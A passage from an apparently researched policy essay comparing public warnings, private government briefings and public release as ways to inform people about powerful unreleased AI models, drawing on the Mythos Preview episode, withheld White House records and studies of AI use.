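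The Office of the National Cyber Director sent that refusal in a letter of 30 October, on behalf of all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
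| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is easy to believe of the 28 messages, because they would show attackers which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool, and they draw on the companies' confidential customer lists. The case for withholding the framework is weaker, because the White House had already shown it to a group of companies and one of its officials had implied that it was unclassified. The framework's seven pages of rules could still include details of how the government protects the models it borrows, but the government could redact those and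 release the rest. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

The draft order of 24 May is the only record the government cited on its legal authority. Anyone who wants to challenge the legal basis for holding back a model can therefore read only the published order, which disclaims any power to require a licence.

Publishing the framework would tell people which models officials examine and who hears the results, but it would not in itself warn anyone about a dangerous model. Officials have restricted the results too. In June they told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tests while the administration put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

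Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. As an example, he wrote that CAISI's tests had found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and so helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). A business can act on such a warning only if it can read it, so a confidential briefing to the NSA would not have helped these businesses.

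### Did agencies act on what they learned?

The best public evidence that officials used their early access is the index of records they withheld. It lists 28 messages, sent over 12 weeks, in which they told companies which partners could have a model before its release. The index doesn't show whether those partners fixed anything.

CISA also acted quickly, telling federal agencies in the week after Trump signed the order to fix the most dangerous kinds of software flaw within three days, as Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports. CyberScoop adds that agencies had 60 days to change their procedures and 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. CISA said it acted because AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

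Confidential testing is unlikely to have prompted this directive. CISA issued it almost two months before the framework was complete, when it was already public knowledge that AI was good at finding flaws. Anthropic had consulted CISA before announcing Mythos Preview, but the agency reportedly had no access to the model in April. The directive may therefore show that an agency can respond to a description of a model without having used it.

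The order also called for a Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws, which opened on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said that without them the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". By the time Protect Democracy sued, the Senate had voted to extend them only to 11 December. Officials may need help from Congress to act on a warning, and that help is harder to win for a programme whose participants and terms are secret.

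Agencies may have done much more than is publicly known. If the NSA privately told a power company about a flaw and the company repaired it, neither would have much reason to announce it. The lack of visible results is therefore weak evidence that confidential warnings fail, but it also leaves supporters unable to show that government testing led to any repair.

### What research on software flaws suggests

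People who find security flaws in software have long warned either the maker alone or the public as well. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that public disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

For example, suppose a maker has the same small chance of finishing a patch each day, and the median patch takes 50 days when the flaw is secret. If disclosure multiplies the daily chance by 2.5, the median falls to about 20 days. Publicity probably works because customers complain and attackers may start using the flaw, so the maker has more to lose by delaying.

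This supports public warnings over confidential ones, but it is weak evidence on whether people need to use the model. A software maker that reads about a flaw already has the product, so its engineers can reproduce the problem. But a hospital that reads about a secret model that can break into networks doesn't know which of its machines are at risk.

A flaw report also identifies who is responsible for fixing the flaw. No one in particular is responsible for acting on a warning that AI will soon disrupt accounting or help people make weapons, so everyone can wait for someone else to act. And publicity can't speed up a response much if the people responding are already working as fast as they can. The volunteers who maintain open-source software had thousands of reports from Anthropic waiting in November. If each flaw had been announced publicly, many maintainers would not have been able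 to fix theirs before attackers exploited them.

### How the world reacted to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the best evidence that a public warning can lead to action without public access. That day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks to make sure the banks were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting on 10 April. Also on 10 April, the Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders, and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

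On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators had to understand the implications of Anthropic's Mythos model quickly, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

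The announcement also seems to have changed American policy. In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met twice with industry about Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was rethinking its opposition to AI safety measures and considering having the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments use. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach.

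But officials who took the warning seriously still had to decide what to do about it. Hassett had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security, Trump withdrew a draft order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The order he signed on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, relied on voluntary participation.

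British regulators were also cautious. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England called the financial industry "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). A day later, the Bank and the trade body UK Finance urged banks and insurers to strengthen their defences by using AI (Davidson 2026, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk*). By late May the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, had told companies to improve their security but did not plan to regulate AI in the sector (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo 2026, *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*).

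These reactions are strong evidence that people will pay attention to a model they can't use, at least if the company is well known and the model threatens something governments already protect. Central bankers have a clear duty to respond to threats to banks, and they know how to organize a meeting about one. It is less clear that a warning about teaching or office jobs would have brought ministers together within ten days, because no institution has the same clear duty to respond.

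Anthropic also published examples of the flaws the model had found, and its partners could confirm that the model worked. A company that announced a dangerous model without naming anyone who had tried it would have found it harder to persuade people.

### Banks with the model and banks without it

The banks' reactions that April offer a rough comparison between reading about a model and using it. Several American banks were testing Mythos Preview. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Most European regulators and banks could not test it. An executive at one big bank told the Financial Times that the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, "but it is too early to know". The new head of the European Banking Authority said its response was just starting.

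The comparison is imperfect because the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had also privately briefed some of the American banks. Executives' statements to reporters also don't prove what their engineers have done. Still, the difference is to be expected, because everyone could see a reason to hold meetings, but the banks with access could also start looking for specific flaws.

The American banks got the model through early access, so their experience doesn't show that public release was necessary. It does suggest that a description of a model works best when someone who can work out what needs repair also has access to the model. Banks that lacked the model could still have done general work, such as replacing old software and limiting what each employee's account can reach. After the meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to invest in detecting threats and to consider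 using leading AI models in their own defence. Companies could follow this advice with models already on sale.

Private briefings are also weaker if nobody tells the recipients what to do next. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published by Notice & Comment, the law student Ovais Rehman Shah objects that the meeting of 7 April produced no rules, written record or public statement. Two of the country's most senior financial officials gave the executives a serious warning but no indication of what they had to do. If hackers later broke into one of the banks, its shareholders could claim that the board had ignored the warning, and neither side could show exactly what the officials had said.

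Shah proposes that officials decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and which institutions must attend. After the meeting, they would send each institution a confidential written summary, which it would have to pass to its board's risk committee, and it would have to document its response. Regulators might resist, since a written record can limit their freedom later and be used in court. But the plan would make a confidential warning more likely to lead to action, without publishing anything that could help an attacker. It would also let regulators check months later what each bank had done.

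### Proofs from models that nobody else can use

Mathematics gives companies an unusual way to show what an unreleased model can do, because other people can check a proof without the model that found it. In the first days of December 2026, Anthropic published a paper by an internal version of Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. OpenAI then published papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result of the OpenAI papers is proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

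Anyone who doubts that the OpenAI model can do research mathematics can run the check. A company can't offer the same assurance about a model's hacking ability, because publishing a working attack would help criminals until the software's makers fixed the flaw.

Even a perfect proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing it used, how much people helped or whether the model is good at anything else. A mathematician can learn from the proof that a problem is no longer a good thesis topic, but a school deciding what mathematics to teach learns much less from it.

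The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, came to expect superintelligence sooner, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

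Patel's example shows that published results can change an informed person's forecast even if he can't use the newest models. It is weaker evidence about the public, because Patel interviews AI researchers for a living and can judge the significance of a hard theorem. He could also use the models already on sale, so his example doesn't isolate the effect of published results.

Specialists can also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. After a run of AI results in theoretical computer science, Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, still didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Access to the latest model might not settle their disagreement, because it is about what future models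 will do.

### What people learn by using AI

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of using AI from the effect of hearing about it. In early 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with university degrees and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that this half finished about 40% faster and that evaluators rated their work 18% higher.

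Two weeks after the experiment, participants who had used ChatGPT in it were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their real jobs. After two months, they were still 1.6 times as likely. Both groups had seen the same publicity about ChatGPT, so the difference came from trying it. The ChatGPT users' concern and excitement about AI also rose temporarily.

The experiment gives the case for public release more support on how people work than on what they believe. About an hour with a model changed what people did at work for at least two months, but its effect on how they felt about AI soon faded. The experiment can't show whether first-hand use changes how anyone votes or what a government does.

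People can also draw the wrong conclusion from using a model themselves. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced software developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the result is not evidence of how useful AI is now. It does show that people can use a tool for weeks and still misjudge an effect that they could have learned about from a careful outside measurement.

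Widespread use can also reveal where an organisation needs to change. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

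A university that knew this could spend more on laboratories and technicians and less on tools for generating ideas. Someone who read a report on what the models could do might have predicted the shift, since faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. But the university would not have known from that prediction which laboratories would fill up first, or that a quarter of scientists would find their backlog shrinking.

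The survey relies on people's own estimates, which can be wrong, and the METR experiment casts particular doubt on the seven-hour figure. The survey also has no comparison group of scientists who had only read about the tools. Even so, the growing backlog resembles the queue of unfixed flaws in open-source software.

### What opinion polls can and cannot show

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Supporters of release could attribute this worry to people's use of AI, while supporters of disclosure could attribute it to reading about the Hugging Face hack and Mythos Preview. The poll is consistent with both explanations, and with others such as fear for one's job or distrust of technology companies.

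Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. People in many of these countries can use the same public models, so access alone can't explain the difference.

A better study would randomly assign people to read an accurate report about a new model, to use the model for a month, or to do neither. The researchers would then measure both what people believed and what they did, such as taking a training course, updating their software or writing to a legislator. A company could run such a study with volunteers shortly before a release, while those assigned only to read about the model can't yet use it.
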